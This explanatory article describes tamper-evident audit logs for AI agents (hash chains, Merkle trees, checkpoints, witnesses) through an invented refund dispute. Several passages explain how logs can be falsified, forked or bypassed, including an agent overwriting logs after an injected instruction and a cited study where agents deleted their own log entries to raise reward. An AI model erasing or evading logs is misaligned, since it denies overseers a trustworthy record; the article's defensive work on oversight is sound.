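# Verifiable audit logs for deployed AI systems: how they work, why operators adopt them, and what they do for trust after a failure

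## What is an audit log of an AI system, and who needs to check it?

An audit log of an AI system is a time-ordered record of events that lets someone check later what the system did. The log is verifiable if an outsider can tell whether anyone has changed it since it was written, without having to trust the company that runs the system. Companies now let AI models issue payments, send emails and edit customer records with little supervision. When such an action goes wrong, the people it affects usually weren't watching, and the log may be the only detailed account of how it happened.

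The operator is the company or body that runs an AI system, for its own use or for customers; *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls it the deployer. An agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, such as a mail server or a payment service. The model itself only produces text. A program called the harness sends the model its input, carries out any tool calls in the reply, and returns the results so that the model can choose the next step. The harness usually writes the log as well. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness is the log's only writer in every one, so a person who reads the log later has no second record to compare it with.

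### A refund of 400 euros

In an invented example, an online shop runs an agent that handles complaints about orders. A customer writes that a 400-euro coffee machine arrived scratched. The shop's policy allows a 10 percent refund for cosmetic damage, and an employee must approve any refund above 100 euros. The harness writes eight log entries.

| Entry | Time | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
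| 1 | Monday 10:02:07 | Message received | Customer reports a scratched coffee machine |
| 2 | Monday 10:02:09 | Order looked up | Price 400 euros |
| 3 | Monday 10:02:10 | Policy read | 10 percent for cosmetic damage; employee approval above 100 euros |
| 4 | Monday 10:02:14 | Refund proposed | 40 euros |
| 5 | Monday 10:02:15 | Refund sent | 400 euros; no approval |
| 6 | Monday 10:02:17 | Confirmation sent | Email to the customer: 400 euros |
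| 7 | Wednesday 09:30:41 | Complaint received | Customer objects to the loss of 360 euros |
| 8 | Thursday 16:12:03 | Case closed | Complaint rejected |

On Tuesday the shop's bookkeeper noticed the payment and took 360 euros back from the customer's card, which explains the complaint. The log has no entry for this because the agent wasn't involved. The bank statement shows that 400 euros left the shop's account on Monday, and nobody disputes this, but there is disagreement about the cause. The agent may have asked for 400 euros by mistake, an employee may have approved the full amount out of goodwill, or the payment company's software may have turned 40 into 400.

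The log's usefulness depends first on what each entry records. A full version of entry 5 would contain the time, the model version, the input that led to the action, the tool call with its arguments (the order number, the card, the amount), the payment company's response, and the approval, if there was one. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database query but omits the search terms and the data returned, so nobody can reconstruct the action. The paper also proves that if a rule depends on a field that all the relevant entries lack, nobody can determine from the log whether the system kept the rule, however many events the log contains. If the shop's harness has no field for approvals, nobody can use that log to check any of the agent's refunds against the 100-euro rule.

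Two log entries can both show an approval but differ considerably in their value as evidence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) compares two sample entries for outgoing emails. One gives the number of a permission issued by a separate server, which an auditor can look up. The other records only a click on "confirm" in the agent's own chat window. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) makes each approval a separate entry that includes the name of the person who decided, the reason, and the model or deployment that the decision covers.

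### Who might falsify the log, and who has to rely on it

The shop has the most obvious motive to change the record. If it changes 400 to 40 in entry 5, the extra zero looks like the payment company's fault. If an employee approved the refund, and the shop's insurance covers the agent's errors but not staff decisions, deleting the approval could let the shop claim the loss. An employee who approved the refund too quickly might also delete the approval without the company's knowledge.

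An AI agent can damage a log without any motive. If the agent has a tool that writes files, and the log is a file on the same machine, an error or an instruction hidden in a customer's message could lead it to overwrite entries. Intruders who rewrite logs are an older problem. *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 article in the *University of Pennsylvania Law Review*, describes this as a common feature of break-ins. Rewriting the logs hides how the attackers got in, and it can let them keep their access even after they are discovered, because the defenders no longer know what to repair.

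The people who need to rely on the record need different things from it. The customer cares about the field that shows whether an employee approved the refund, since approval would strengthen the claim to keep the money. The insurer wants the same field for the opposite reason. A court has to know whether the log it is shown is the one that existed on Monday morning. A regulator would probably care little about a single refund and ask how often the agent breaks the 100-euro rule, which means checking thousands of cases.

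The operator's own staff also need to check the log, and may well be its most frequent readers. Ojewale and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank whose assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, the bank's risk team has to find out which version of the model was live that day, which instructions and settings it used, and who had approved them. This is hard even for a bank with nothing to hide because, they write, in many real deployments those facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

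### Why an ordinary log does not settle the matter

Suppose the shop gives the court a log in which entry 5 reads 40 euros. The payment company replies that its software received a request for 400, and that someone at the shop must have edited the entry. On most computers a log is an ordinary file, so anyone with the right access can rewrite it into something that, in the words of *Accountable Algorithms*, "bears no relation to what a system's software actually did". The file's last-modified date can't rule out an edit, because the same person can reset it.

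Operators usually protect the log by restricting access to it, or by immediately sending each entry to a separate machine that accepts new entries but rejects changes to existing ones. This works reasonably well against an intruder or a misbehaving agent, but does little against the shop, which owns the separate machine and holds its passwords.

Even an honest shop can't prove that entry 5 read 40 euros from the start, so its log carries only as much weight as its word. Courts do decide cases that involve editable records, but they rely mostly on witnesses and other documents, and the log adds little. Nian and colleagues rank log protection from none, through append-only storage and linked hashes, to digital signatures. They count a database table that staff can edit as weak evidence, even if it is convenient for daily work.

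### Hash, signature and commitment

Three tools from cryptography make it possible to do better. All of them predate modern AI by decades.

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from data of any length. The *hash function* entry in the online glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) compares the code to a fingerprint. It requires that it be infeasible to find an input that produces a given hash, or to find two different inputs with the same hash. A tiny change in the data gives a completely different hash. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If someone outside the shop has kept the hash of entry 5 since Monday, recalculating the hash and comparing it with the saved one will reveal a change from 400 to 40.

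A digital signature ties a piece of data to the holder of a secret key. The signer has two matching keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone may know. Software uses the private key and the data to create a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the data. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature provides proof of origin and protection against alteration, but does not keep the data confidential. If the shop signs its confirmation email, the customer can show that the figure of 400 euros came from the shop and that nobody has changed it since. The signature does not show that the content is true, and the shop can sign a second version as easily as the first, so the signed email is strong evidence largely because the customer has a copy.

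A cryptographic commitment lets someone fix a statement now and reveal it later. Garfinkel's *Tour Of Emerging Cryptographic Technologies* gives the example of WikiLeaks, which has posted hashes of documents on Twitter before releasing the documents. In at least one case the released files did not match the hash, so someone had modified them after it was posted.

A bare hash doesn't hide short or predictable data. The payment company could hash all 100,000 amounts from one cent to 1,000 euros and see which one matches. The shop can prevent this by hashing the amount together with a secret random number. University of Edinburgh's *Bit Commitment* page gives the standard form as commit(*m*, *r*) = *H*(*m* || *r*), where *m* is the message, *r* is the random number, *H* is the hash function, and the double bar means that one follows the other. On Monday the shop sends the insurer this value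 for entry 5, which reveals nothing about the amount. In a later dispute, the shop reveals *m* and *r* and the insurer repeats the calculation, so the shop cannot claim it committed to 40 when it committed to 400.

In each of these cases, the protection depends on a record the shop no longer controls, whether a copy in the customer's inbox, a post on a public website, or a number held by the insurer. If the shop keeps a hash only on its own disk, next to the entry, it can replace both, so the hash gives no protection against the shop. Sending out a separate hash for every entry would soon become a burden. Hash chains and Merkle trees avoid this by combining hashes so that one short value can represent a whole log.

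### Checkable without being public

A verifiable log differs from a transparency report, which is a summary that the operator writes and publishes, perhaps once a year. The shop might report that its agent issued 12,000 refunds and got 0.3 percent of them wrong, but readers cannot trace either figure back to individual refunds. Ojewale and colleagues draw a similar contrast with model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish with a model. A model card is a curated snapshot of one release, while an audit trail keeps growing as people change and use the system.

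A verifiable log can stay private. The insurer in the example holds a value that reveals no names or amounts, and the shop discloses the eight entries for this case only when a dispute arises. Ojewale and colleagues propose something similar for companies that supply each other with models. A company publishes a signed reference to a log entry, along with a few harmless fields such as the model version, and an auditor can confirm that the entry exists and is unaltered without reading the confidential part. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* goes further by describing a record-keeping system for government access to encrypted data in which anyone can verify the audits, while both the records and the rules they must satisfy stay secret. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

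There are good reasons to keep such logs closed. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of what people do, information about an agent may amount to information about its user, which operators or governments could use for surveillance. They suggest limiting both the detail and the quantity of the information outsiders can access. Detail can range from summary statistics through records without names to fully identifiable ones, and quantity from the whole log down to single records that a party must request with a compelling reason. Privacy also limits what outsiders can check. If the shop refuses to open its entries, the insurer's number proves only that the shop committed to something on Monday, and the insurer needs a contract or a court order to see the entries.

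### Where the proposal for AI came from

Governments and companies were using tamper-evident records, in which later changes can be detected, before anyone proposed them for AI agents. Garfinkel mentions the Estonian government, which began protecting its logs of changes to some official documents this way in 2008, and a 2017 Google DeepMind project for Britain's National Health Service.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) was an early and detailed proposal for AI development in general. AI companies had published many ethics principles, but outsiders could not tell whether the companies kept to them. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make verifiable claims instead, meaning falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence and arguments. Audit trails were one of ten mechanisms they recommended for this. They pointed to the flight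 data recorders in commercial aircraft, noted that AI had no comparable standards, and asked standards bodies to write some for safety-critical uses.

Chan and colleagues applied the idea to AI agents four years later. They assessed activity logs, agent identifiers and real-time monitoring as ways to improve visibility, which they define as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They noted that a tool's provider can keep a log as well as the operator. In the shop's case, the tool's provider would be the payment company. They asked for more work on the harms to privacy before these measures are adopted.

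In January 2026, Ojewale and colleagues included tamper evidence in their definition of an audit trail and released a small open-source program that uses a hash to link each entry to the one before it. Experts who met in Singapore that May listed auditability among ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

Zhao examines the claims themselves through a constructed case in which a firm states that "a person approves every external email". Its agent sends a document to a press address after someone clicks "confirm" in the chat window, but the server that issues permissions has none on file for that email. It is hard to say whether the firm's statement was false, because it does not specify what counts as approval, which period it covers or which records would decide the matter, and a signed log does not supply those details. Zhao asks for four things before anyone opens the records: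 the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records to be used and who writes each one, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict may be that the records support the claim, contradict it or are not enough to decide it. A shop's claim that "our agent follows the refund policy" does not meet these requirements. The shop could claim instead that in March, under version 3 of the policy, the staff system held an employee's approval for every refund above 100 euros before the payment company received the request. An auditor could check that against the agent's log, the staff system and the payment company's records.

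## How does cryptography reveal that a log was changed?

Logging software can make each new entry's hash also depend on every earlier entry. Anyone who knows the newest hash can then detect a change anywhere in the log. But as with the hash of a single entry, this reveals a change made by the operator only if an outsider received the hash before the change.

### Linking each entry to the one before

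In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The formula is

*h*ᵢ = *H*(entryᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

where *H* is the hash function, entryᵢ is the content of entry number *i*, and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash of the previous entry. Entry 1 has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value, such as a row of zeros.

The table shows the chain for the shop's eight entries, with invented four-character codes in place of real hashes. The last column gives the hashes after someone at the shop changes the refund in entry 5 from 400 to 40 euros.

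| Entry | Event | Stored hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry, original log | Hash of this entry, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Message received | 0000 | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | Order looked up | a41c | 7f0e | 7f0e |
| 3 | Policy read | 7f0e | c2d9 | c2d9 |
| 4 | Refund proposed | c2d9 | 19b6 | 19b6 |
| 5 | Refund sent | 19b6 | e873 | **5d02** |
| 6 | Confirmation sent | e873 | 3ac8 | 3ac8 |
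| 7 | Complaint received | 3ac8 | 90f1 | 90f1 |
| 8 | Case closed | 90f1 | b55a | b55a |

To check the log, an auditor recalculates the hash of each entry and compares it with the value stored in the next one. The first four entries pass. Entry 5 now hashes to 5d02, but entry 6 stores e873, so the check fails. The remaining checks pass, so the problem lies in entry 5 or in the hash stored in entry 6.

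An unaltered log can fail the same check if the software writes an entry in two different ways. The amounts 400 and 400.00 are equal, but their hashes differ. JSON, a common text format for logs, allows this because it does not fix the order of fields or the form of numbers. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), a prototype log for AI agents, avoids the problem by giving every entry a single fixed binary encoding.

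A hash chain does not reveal every change. Entry 8 is the last, so no other entry contains its hash, and the shop can change "complaint rejected" to "complaint upheld" without breaking a link. The shop can also delete entries 7 and 8, which removes all record of the complaint and leaves six entries that still form a valid chain.

The most serious gap is that anyone who can write to the whole file can repair the chain after an edit. Suppose the shop changes entry 5 and puts its new hash, 5d02, into entry 6. This changes the hash of entry 6, so the shop updates entry 7, and then entry 8. After these three replacements, which take a computer well under a second, every link matches again. The only remaining trace is that the hash of entry 8 has changed, which only someone who noted the old value, b55a, can detect.

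*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes an agent harness that keeps a hash-chained record of its checks, which a third party can verify using only the folder that the run leaves behind. A check like this will catch a careless edit, but it can't by itself rule out that the operator rebuilt the whole record before handing over the folder.

### Keys that the machine erases

A secret key can stop an intruder from repairing the chain. Software can use it to calculate a message authentication code, a short code that depends on both the data and the key. Someone without the key can't produce the right code for changed data. But the log machine needs the key to write entries, so an intruder who takes over the machine gets the key too.

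Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), and its journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999), dealt with this by replacing the key after every entry. The log machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same key, *A*₁. For each entry, the log machine then does the following:

1. It calculates the chain hash and adds an authentication code made with the current key.
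2. It hashes the current key to get the next one, so *A*₂ comes from *A*₁ and *A*₃ from *A*₂.
3. It permanently erases the old key.

Nobody can run a hash function backwards, so *A*₇ does not reveal *A*₆ or any earlier key. An intruder who breaks in after entry 6 finds only *A*₇ and can't make a valid code for a new version of entry 5. The trusted machine still has *A*₁, so it can calculate every later key and check every code.

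The intruder can still delete entries, but the trusted machine can detect the deletion. If entries 5 and 6 disappear and the log continues, the next entry has a code made with *A*₇ where the trusted machine expects *A*₅. If the log simply stops, it lacks the closing entry that the scheme requires. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), call this protection forward integrity. It covers only what the machine wrote before the break-in, because afterwards, as Schneier and Kelsey put it, the machine will write whatever the attacker wants.

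This helps an honest operator because it protects earlier entries against an intruder, and against an agent that overwrites the log file by mistake. It does not stop the shop from rewriting its own entries, because the shop sets up the machine and can copy *A*₁ before the first entry. Hashing that key four times gives *A*₅, with which the shop can write a new entry 5 and then recompute the codes for entries 6 to 8. Schneier and Kelsey list, among the uses of their scheme, a computer whose owner might want to change past entries. But they assume that the machine destroys its old keys, and an outsider has no way to confirm this for a server in the shop's back office.

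Giving the insurer a copy of *A*₁ doesn't solve the problem, because the rewritten log has correct codes and would pass the insurer's check. With that copy, the insurer could also forge entries, and a court could not tell which of the two had done it. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter object to secret-key schemes partly for a similar reason: the public cannot verify them, which rules them out for uses such as public financial auditing.

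With digital signatures, the verifier needs only public keys and cannot forge anything. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) reproduces a message in which Kelsey credits Jason Holt with extending the scheme in this way. Kelsey cautions that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. A shop that kept its first private key can re-sign a false history as easily as it can recalculate authentication codes.

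### Proving one entry without showing the rest

Another drawback of hash chains is that proving one entry belongs to the log can take a lot of data. Suppose the insurer has the hash of entry 8 and wants proof that entry 5 belongs to the same log. The shop has to supply everything needed to recalculate the chain from entry 5 to entry 8. In a log with millions of entries, proving a single refund can mean recalculating the chain across millions of them.

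A Merkle tree shortens the proof by combining hashes in pairs. In the diagram, N5 is the hash of entry 5, N5–6 is the hash of N5 and N6 together, and N5–8 is the hash of N5–6 and N7–8. The single hash at the top, the root, depends on all eight entries.

```
                      root
               /                \
           N1–4                  N5–8
          /    \                /    \
      N1–2      N3–4        N5–6      N7–8
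      /  \      /  \        /  \      /  \
    N1    N2  N3    N4    N5    N6  N7    N8
```

To prove that entry 5 is in the log, the shop gives the insurer the entry and three hashes: N6, N7–8 and N1–4. The insurer makes four calculations:

1. N5 = *H*(entry 5)
2. N5–6 = *H*(N5, N6)
3. N5–8 = *H*(N5–6, N7–8)
4. root = *H*(N1–4, N5–8)

If the result equals the root the insurer already holds, entry 5 is unchanged. If the shop has changed 400 to 40, N5 is different, and so is every hash above it, including the root. To make the false entry fit, the shop would have to find other data with a matching hash, which a sound hash function makes infeasible.

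Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of *N* entries, the proof needs log₂ *N* hashes, rounded up, and must state whether each hash goes on the left or the right (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992, *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*). A proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes. Crosby and Wallach tested a log of 80 million events, and their program could prove any chosen event with about 3 kilobytes. A hash chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes.

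The insurer sees only the hashes of the other entries. But entry 6 is easy to guess because it records an email that confirms 400 euros, so the shop should include a secret random number in each entry before hashing it, as with the commitments described earlier.

The tree can also prove that a log has only grown. Suppose the insurer received the root of the shop's log on Monday evening, when it had six entries, and another root on Thursday evening, when it had eight. Leaving aside a placeholder that Crosby and Wallach put in the empty part of the tree, the two roots are:

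- Monday: *H*(N1–4, N5–6)
- Thursday: *H*(N1–4, *H*(N5–6, N7–8))

The shop sends N1–4, N5–6 and N7–8. The insurer uses the first two to recalculate Monday's root and all three to recalculate Thursday's. If both match, the insurer knows, without reading any entries, that the first six are the same in both logs. If the shop changed entry 5 on Tuesday, N5–6 changed with it, and no set of three hashes will produce both roots.

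Crosby and Wallach define tamper evidence by combining the growth check with inclusion proofs. If a log passes the growth check between two roots, and someone proves that an entry with the same number is included under each root, the two entries must be identical. Inclusion proofs alone would not be enough, because each root could belong to a different version of the log's history.

They also describe a way to search the log without trusting the operator's search results. Each node in the tree holds a summary of the entries below it, which for the shop could be the largest refund sent. An auditor who asks for all refunds above 100 euros receives entry 5, along with the hash and summary of each branch left out. The summary for entries 1 to 4 is zero, so the auditor doesn't need to open that half of the tree. The hashes further up cover the summaries, so the shop can't lower one without changing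 the root. This would help a regulator who wants to know how often the agent breaks the 100-euro rule. The search covers only refunds that the harness recorded, and it works only if each entry's own summary is right, which the auditor can test by opening a sample.

### Why an outsider has to hold the checkpoint

A Merkle tree is no harder to rebuild than a chain. If the shop changes entry 5 on Friday and recalculates the tree, it gets a new root, and all its proofs verify against that root. In the example, the insurer can detect the change because it already holds Monday's root.

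Operators normally hand over the root in a checkpoint, a signed statement that also gives the number of entries. With that number, the insurer can detect whether the shop has cut entries off the end of the log, which a chain alone doesn't allow. If Thursday's checkpoint covers eight entries, the shop can't pass off a six-entry log as complete on Friday. The signature lets the insurer prove to a court that the checkpoint came from the shop.

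A witness is a party outside the operator's control that stores these checkpoints. It doesn't need to see the log, but before accepting a new checkpoint it asks for proof that the log has grown from the previous one. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will check a particular checkpoint can change the entries it covers. They assume that there is at least one auditor who can't be corrupted.

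The longer the interval between checkpoints, the more time there is to change an entry undetected. If the shop sends a checkpoint every evening, it can alter a 10:02 a.m. entry until then. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that if an agent produces one event per second, a checkpoint after every 100 events gives an attacker up to 100 seconds to change an entry, and a checkpoint after every 1,000 events gives about 17 minutes.

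In the refund example, the harness could calculate the root of the first five entries before it sends the confirmation email, and include a signed checkpoint in the message to the customer. The customer would then have held evidence of the 400 euros since 10:02:17 on Monday. But a customer may delete the email, or may later agree with the shop to pretend it never existed, perhaps to deceive the insurer. Crosby and Wallach therefore require customers to pass checkpoints on to auditors immediately, before they have a reason to collude.

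*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) is the oldest of these proposals. It begins with a service that stores a copy of each document and notes the date. Such a service sees private documents, needs a lot of storage, and can record a false date. Sending a hash instead of the document solves the first two problems but not the third.

A timestamping service can expose false dates by linking the certificates of different customers. Each certificate contains its number, the time, the customer's identity, the hash received, and information from the previous certificate. The service also tells each customer who received the next one. Suppose the shop bribes the service on Friday to issue a certificate dated Monday for a falsified log. Other customers already hold Monday's certificates. A suspicious insurer can ask the customer listed as next for their certificate, which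 will contain a hash that doesn't match the falsified log. The only remaining fraud is to prepare a chain of fake certificates longer than the most suspicious challenger would check.

Another version of the scheme needs no central service. The hash of the document feeds a random-number generator, which selects a fixed number of other users to sign the hash together with the time. The shop can't pick its friends as witnesses, because the hash determines who is selected. Changing the document produces a new selection, but if half of all users were willing to lie and the scheme required 40 signatures, the shop would have to try about a trillion versions before it drew 40 liars.

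Bayer and colleagues proposed combining the hashes of many users' documents into one tree and printing the root in a newspaper advertisement. Libraries would keep the paper on microfilm, so a forger would have to alter copies in many places. Each user would need to keep only their document and the hashes on its path to the root.

**Other operators.** Two companies can exchange the current hashes of their logs, and each can record the other's hash as an entry in its own log. Schneier and Kelsey suggest this for machines that keep logs with their method. *Secure History Preservation through Timeline Entanglement* (Maniatis and Baker, 2002) extends the idea to services that do not trust each other. To change an old entry undetected, the shop would also need a change in the other company's log, and in the logs of any partners that company has exchanged hashes with.

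A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, so that no single company can rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues collect 100 log entries into a batch, calculate its Merkle root, and hash that root together with the result for the previous batch. They publish only the resulting 32 bytes on a blockchain, and the operator keeps the entries. Because each published value depends on the one before it, a missing batch leaves a visible gap.

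Bindschaedler and colleagues argue for a blockchain because two companies in dispute don't need to have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. They would need that agreement to use a time-stamping service or a shared public log, such as those that record website certificates. The advantage is limited, because the verifier still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the operator and get the log entry and its proof from somewhere. The researchers acknowledge both points and say that a time-stamping service or a shared log may be cheaper and simpler for parties that already have an agreed auditor. The shop and its insurer could name one in their contract, so a blockchain would probably add little for them.

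*Cryptographically Secure Digital Time-Stamping to Support Trust Management*, a later text by Haber and Stornetta, reduces the conditions for secure time-stamping to two, one-way hash functions and the reliable availability of certain hash values. A checkpoint that the witness loses is therefore no better than one it never received. A checkpoint proves only that the entries existed by a certain time, so a shop that writes a false entry on Monday can get a genuine Monday timestamp for it.

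### Showing different logs to different people

An operator can also keep two versions of its log. Suppose the shop sends out its first checkpoint on Friday, after learning about the mistaken refund. It gives the payment company a log in which entry 5 reads 40 euros and blames the payment software for adding a zero. It gives the insurer a log in which entry 5 reads 400 euros and files a claim for an error by the agent. If both believe it, the shop recovers the loss twice.

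Neither party can discover alone that the shop has shown them different logs. Each log has valid hashes and a valid signature, and the shop can extend both for years with correct growth proofs. The parties can detect the fraud by comparing checkpoints. If the checkpoints have the same number of entries but different roots, the shop's signatures on both are strong evidence against it. If the numbers of entries differ, the parties can ask the shop to prove that the shorter log grew into the longer one, which it cannot do.

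The shop will not be caught if the payment company and the insurer never talk to each other. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors regularly exchange the checkpoints they have received, or that the operator publish each checkpoint where everyone sees the same one. A common witness also works, provided that both parties refuse any checkpoint the witness has not recorded.

In the blockchain design, if one account publishes two values for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct. An operator could presumably avoid this rule by publishing each version from a separate account and telling each party about only one of the accounts, so it should announce its account publicly.

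### An experiment with a 10,000-event log

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much each layer of protection adds. They generated an artificial log of 10,000 events that imitated an agent's tool calls, including file edits, database queries and approvals. They then attacked it at ten positions, eight spread evenly through the log and two at the last two events. At each position they tried four kinds of tampering: editing an event, deleting it, swapping the order of events, and splitting the log into two diverging copies. The table gives the share of positions at which the verifier detected the tampering.

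| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle tree | Chain, tree and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deletion | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordering | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Diverging copies | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The verifier raised no false alarms. Changes to a plain log went undetected, even after the researchers gave it a more detailed format, because the log contained no hashes to compare.

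The hash chain missed one edit in ten and one deletion in ten, both at the last event. No later event contained that event's hash, so editing or deleting it broke no link. The chain caught the changes to the second-to-last event because the last event still held its original hash. It caught every reordering because swapping two neighboring events always breaks at least one link.

The 90 percent figure represents nine positions out of ten, and the researchers deliberately included the end of the log, so it is a poor guide to how often a chain would fail in practice. A chain should catch an edit at any of the 9,999 positions before the last. But an attacker who understands the method would edit the last event, or would recalculate the hashes after the edit.

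Adding a Merkle tree made edits to the final event detectable. When the software completed a batch of 100 events, it stored the hash of every event in the batch, including the last, so an edited final event no longer matched its stored hash. The design of the test helped a little, since 10,000 is an exact multiple of 100 and every event was in a completed batch. In a log that stopped at event 10,050, the last 50 events would presumably have been protected only by the hash chain until the next batch was complete.

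The test with diverging copies is the most relevant to a dishonest operator. The researchers recorded one log and published its batch hashes on a blockchain, then used a separate recorder to make a second version that split off from the first. Both versions were internally consistent, so checking the hash chain and the Merkle tree revealed nothing wrong. Comparison with the published hashes exposed the false version at all ten positions. An operator who rewrites an entry and recalculates everything after it also produces a consistent log, so the 100 percent for edits in the Merkle column applies only to an attacker who leaves the stored hashes unchanged.

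The detection results come from a single run on artificial data, but more runs would probably not change them much because they follow from how the hashes fit together. Bindschaedler and colleagues add that detecting whether the end of a log was removed after a break-in requires copies on another machine. The experiment supports keeping checkpoints outside the operator's control, but it doesn't show that the checkpoints have to be on a blockchain, because the researchers did not test a time-stamping service or signed summaries.

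### Keeping old logs valid as methods weaken

A dispute over a mortgage or a medical decision may arise many years after the event. By then the cryptography may have failed because computers have become faster, mathematicians have found better attacks, or private keys have leaked. If someone breaks the signature method that the shop used in 2026, anyone with the technique can forge a checkpoint that looks the same as one the shop signed that year.

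In 1992, Bayer and colleagues described a way to keep a signature credible after its signature method fails. While the method is still sound, the owner has the document and its signature time-stamped together. The timestamp later shows that the signature existed when only the real signer could have made it. Timestamps can be renewed in the same way, with a new, stronger timestamp that covers both the document and its old timestamp certificate.

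The new timestamp needs to cover the document as well as the old certificate. The certificate contains only the document's old hash, so if the old hash function fails, a forger may be able to produce a second document with the same hash and attach it to the renewed certificate. In 1991, Haber and Stornetta thought it was enough to renew the certificate alone. They corrected the mistake with Bayer the following year.

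If the hash function is in doubt, the shop can't renew its log just by signing the old root again with a new key. It has to build a new tree from the eight entries with a stronger hash function, then send the new root and the old checkpoint to a witness or a time-stamping service. The witness should first have someone confirm that the entries still match the old root, because otherwise the shop could use the renewal to insert a changed entry. An operator that has deleted old entries and kept only their hashes can't renew them this way.

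Renewal has to happen before the old method fails, and the public may not learn of a failure right away. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to these standards by several years, to the first half of 2027.

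An operator can't tell from the statement whether its own signatures are affected. The cautious course is to adopt a post-quantum signature method for new checkpoints and to get fresh timestamps for the old ones now. Switching once may not be enough, because post-quantum methods can also turn out to be weak. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that an AI model helped find an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme built to resist quantum computers, though no system in production was affected. According to Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), the US National Security Agency wants operators of national security systems to switch sooner and to be able to replace one algorithm with another. For a log, being able to replace algorithms means recording which hash function and signature method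 each checkpoint uses, so that a later verifier knows how to check it.

Checkpoints that outsiders already hold are less vulnerable than the signatures on them. Haber and Stornetta observed that the links between their certificates fix the order of events without signatures. A root printed in a newspaper in 2026 will still reveal a change to entry 5 after the shop's signature method has failed, as long as the hash function remains secure.

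## Does an unchanged log show everything the system did?

An unchanged log can still omit events. Hash chains, Merkle trees and witnesses protect the entries that the harness wrote, but they can't reveal an event it didn't log.

Suppose that at 14:20 on the same Monday, the shop's agent refunds 250 euros to a second customer without an employee's approval, and the harness does not log it. On Thursday the log still has its eight entries. Every link in the chain matches, and so do the checkpoints that the insurer received on Monday and Thursday evening. But the payment company's records for Monday list two refunds, one of 400 euros and one of 250.

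This log has integrity because nobody has changed its entries since the harness wrote them, but it is incomplete because a relevant event is missing. An intact log can also be false if the harness recorded a wrong amount.

### How events go missing

A crash is the simplest cause of missing entries. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested a program that decides whether each of an agent's tool calls may run and adds the decision to a hash chain before returning it. A test client kept its own list of the decisions it received, which Shaw later compared with the chain. In five runs, Shaw set the database to confirm entries before saving them to disk, and then crashed it. The database lost seven decisions that the client had already received, at least one in each run. All five chains still verified because the lost entries were the newest.

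With the safer database setting, no such decision went missing in 70 runs and about 156,000 requests, even though Shaw crashed, froze or cut off one component after another. But the chain also held 287 decisions that never reached the client, so a "refund allowed" entry doesn't prove that a refund went out. The tests ran on one laptop and covered accidents, not a dishonest operator.

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) describes this kind of design as complete "by construction", meaning that no action can take effect until its log entry exists. Telling the agent to log its own actions doesn't meet that standard, since a bug or a dishonest operator could cause it to skip an entry. Even with this design, an action that doesn't pass through the program leaves no entry.

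Logs often miss what an agent does through scripts. *Agent-Warden* (2026) points out that a harness's own log may omit operations performed by a script the agent wrote or by a program that script started. In an experiment reported in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), an agent could call tools one at a time or put many operations into one script. It ran 86 percent of its 1,283 actions through scripts, and the harness and the gateway each logged a whole script as a single call. Theodoro also cites a study in which agents deleted their own log entries when asked, and did so unprompted when it raised their reward.

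A log may also omit failed attempts. Suppose the agent requests a 400-euro refund, the shop's software blocks it for lack of approval, and the agent then sends five refunds of 80 euros. If the harness records only successful calls, the log shows just five small refunds that follow the rules. Nian and colleagues describe a similar case in which an email goes out on the second attempt. They add that an auditor may be unable to tell whether a step such as an approval never happened or was not recorded.

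### What existing frameworks record

Dai and colleagues began studying this problem by examining the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, most of them for programming, to see whether each keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. They took the name *Hearsay* from the courtroom rule that a party's account of its own conduct does not prove that conduct.

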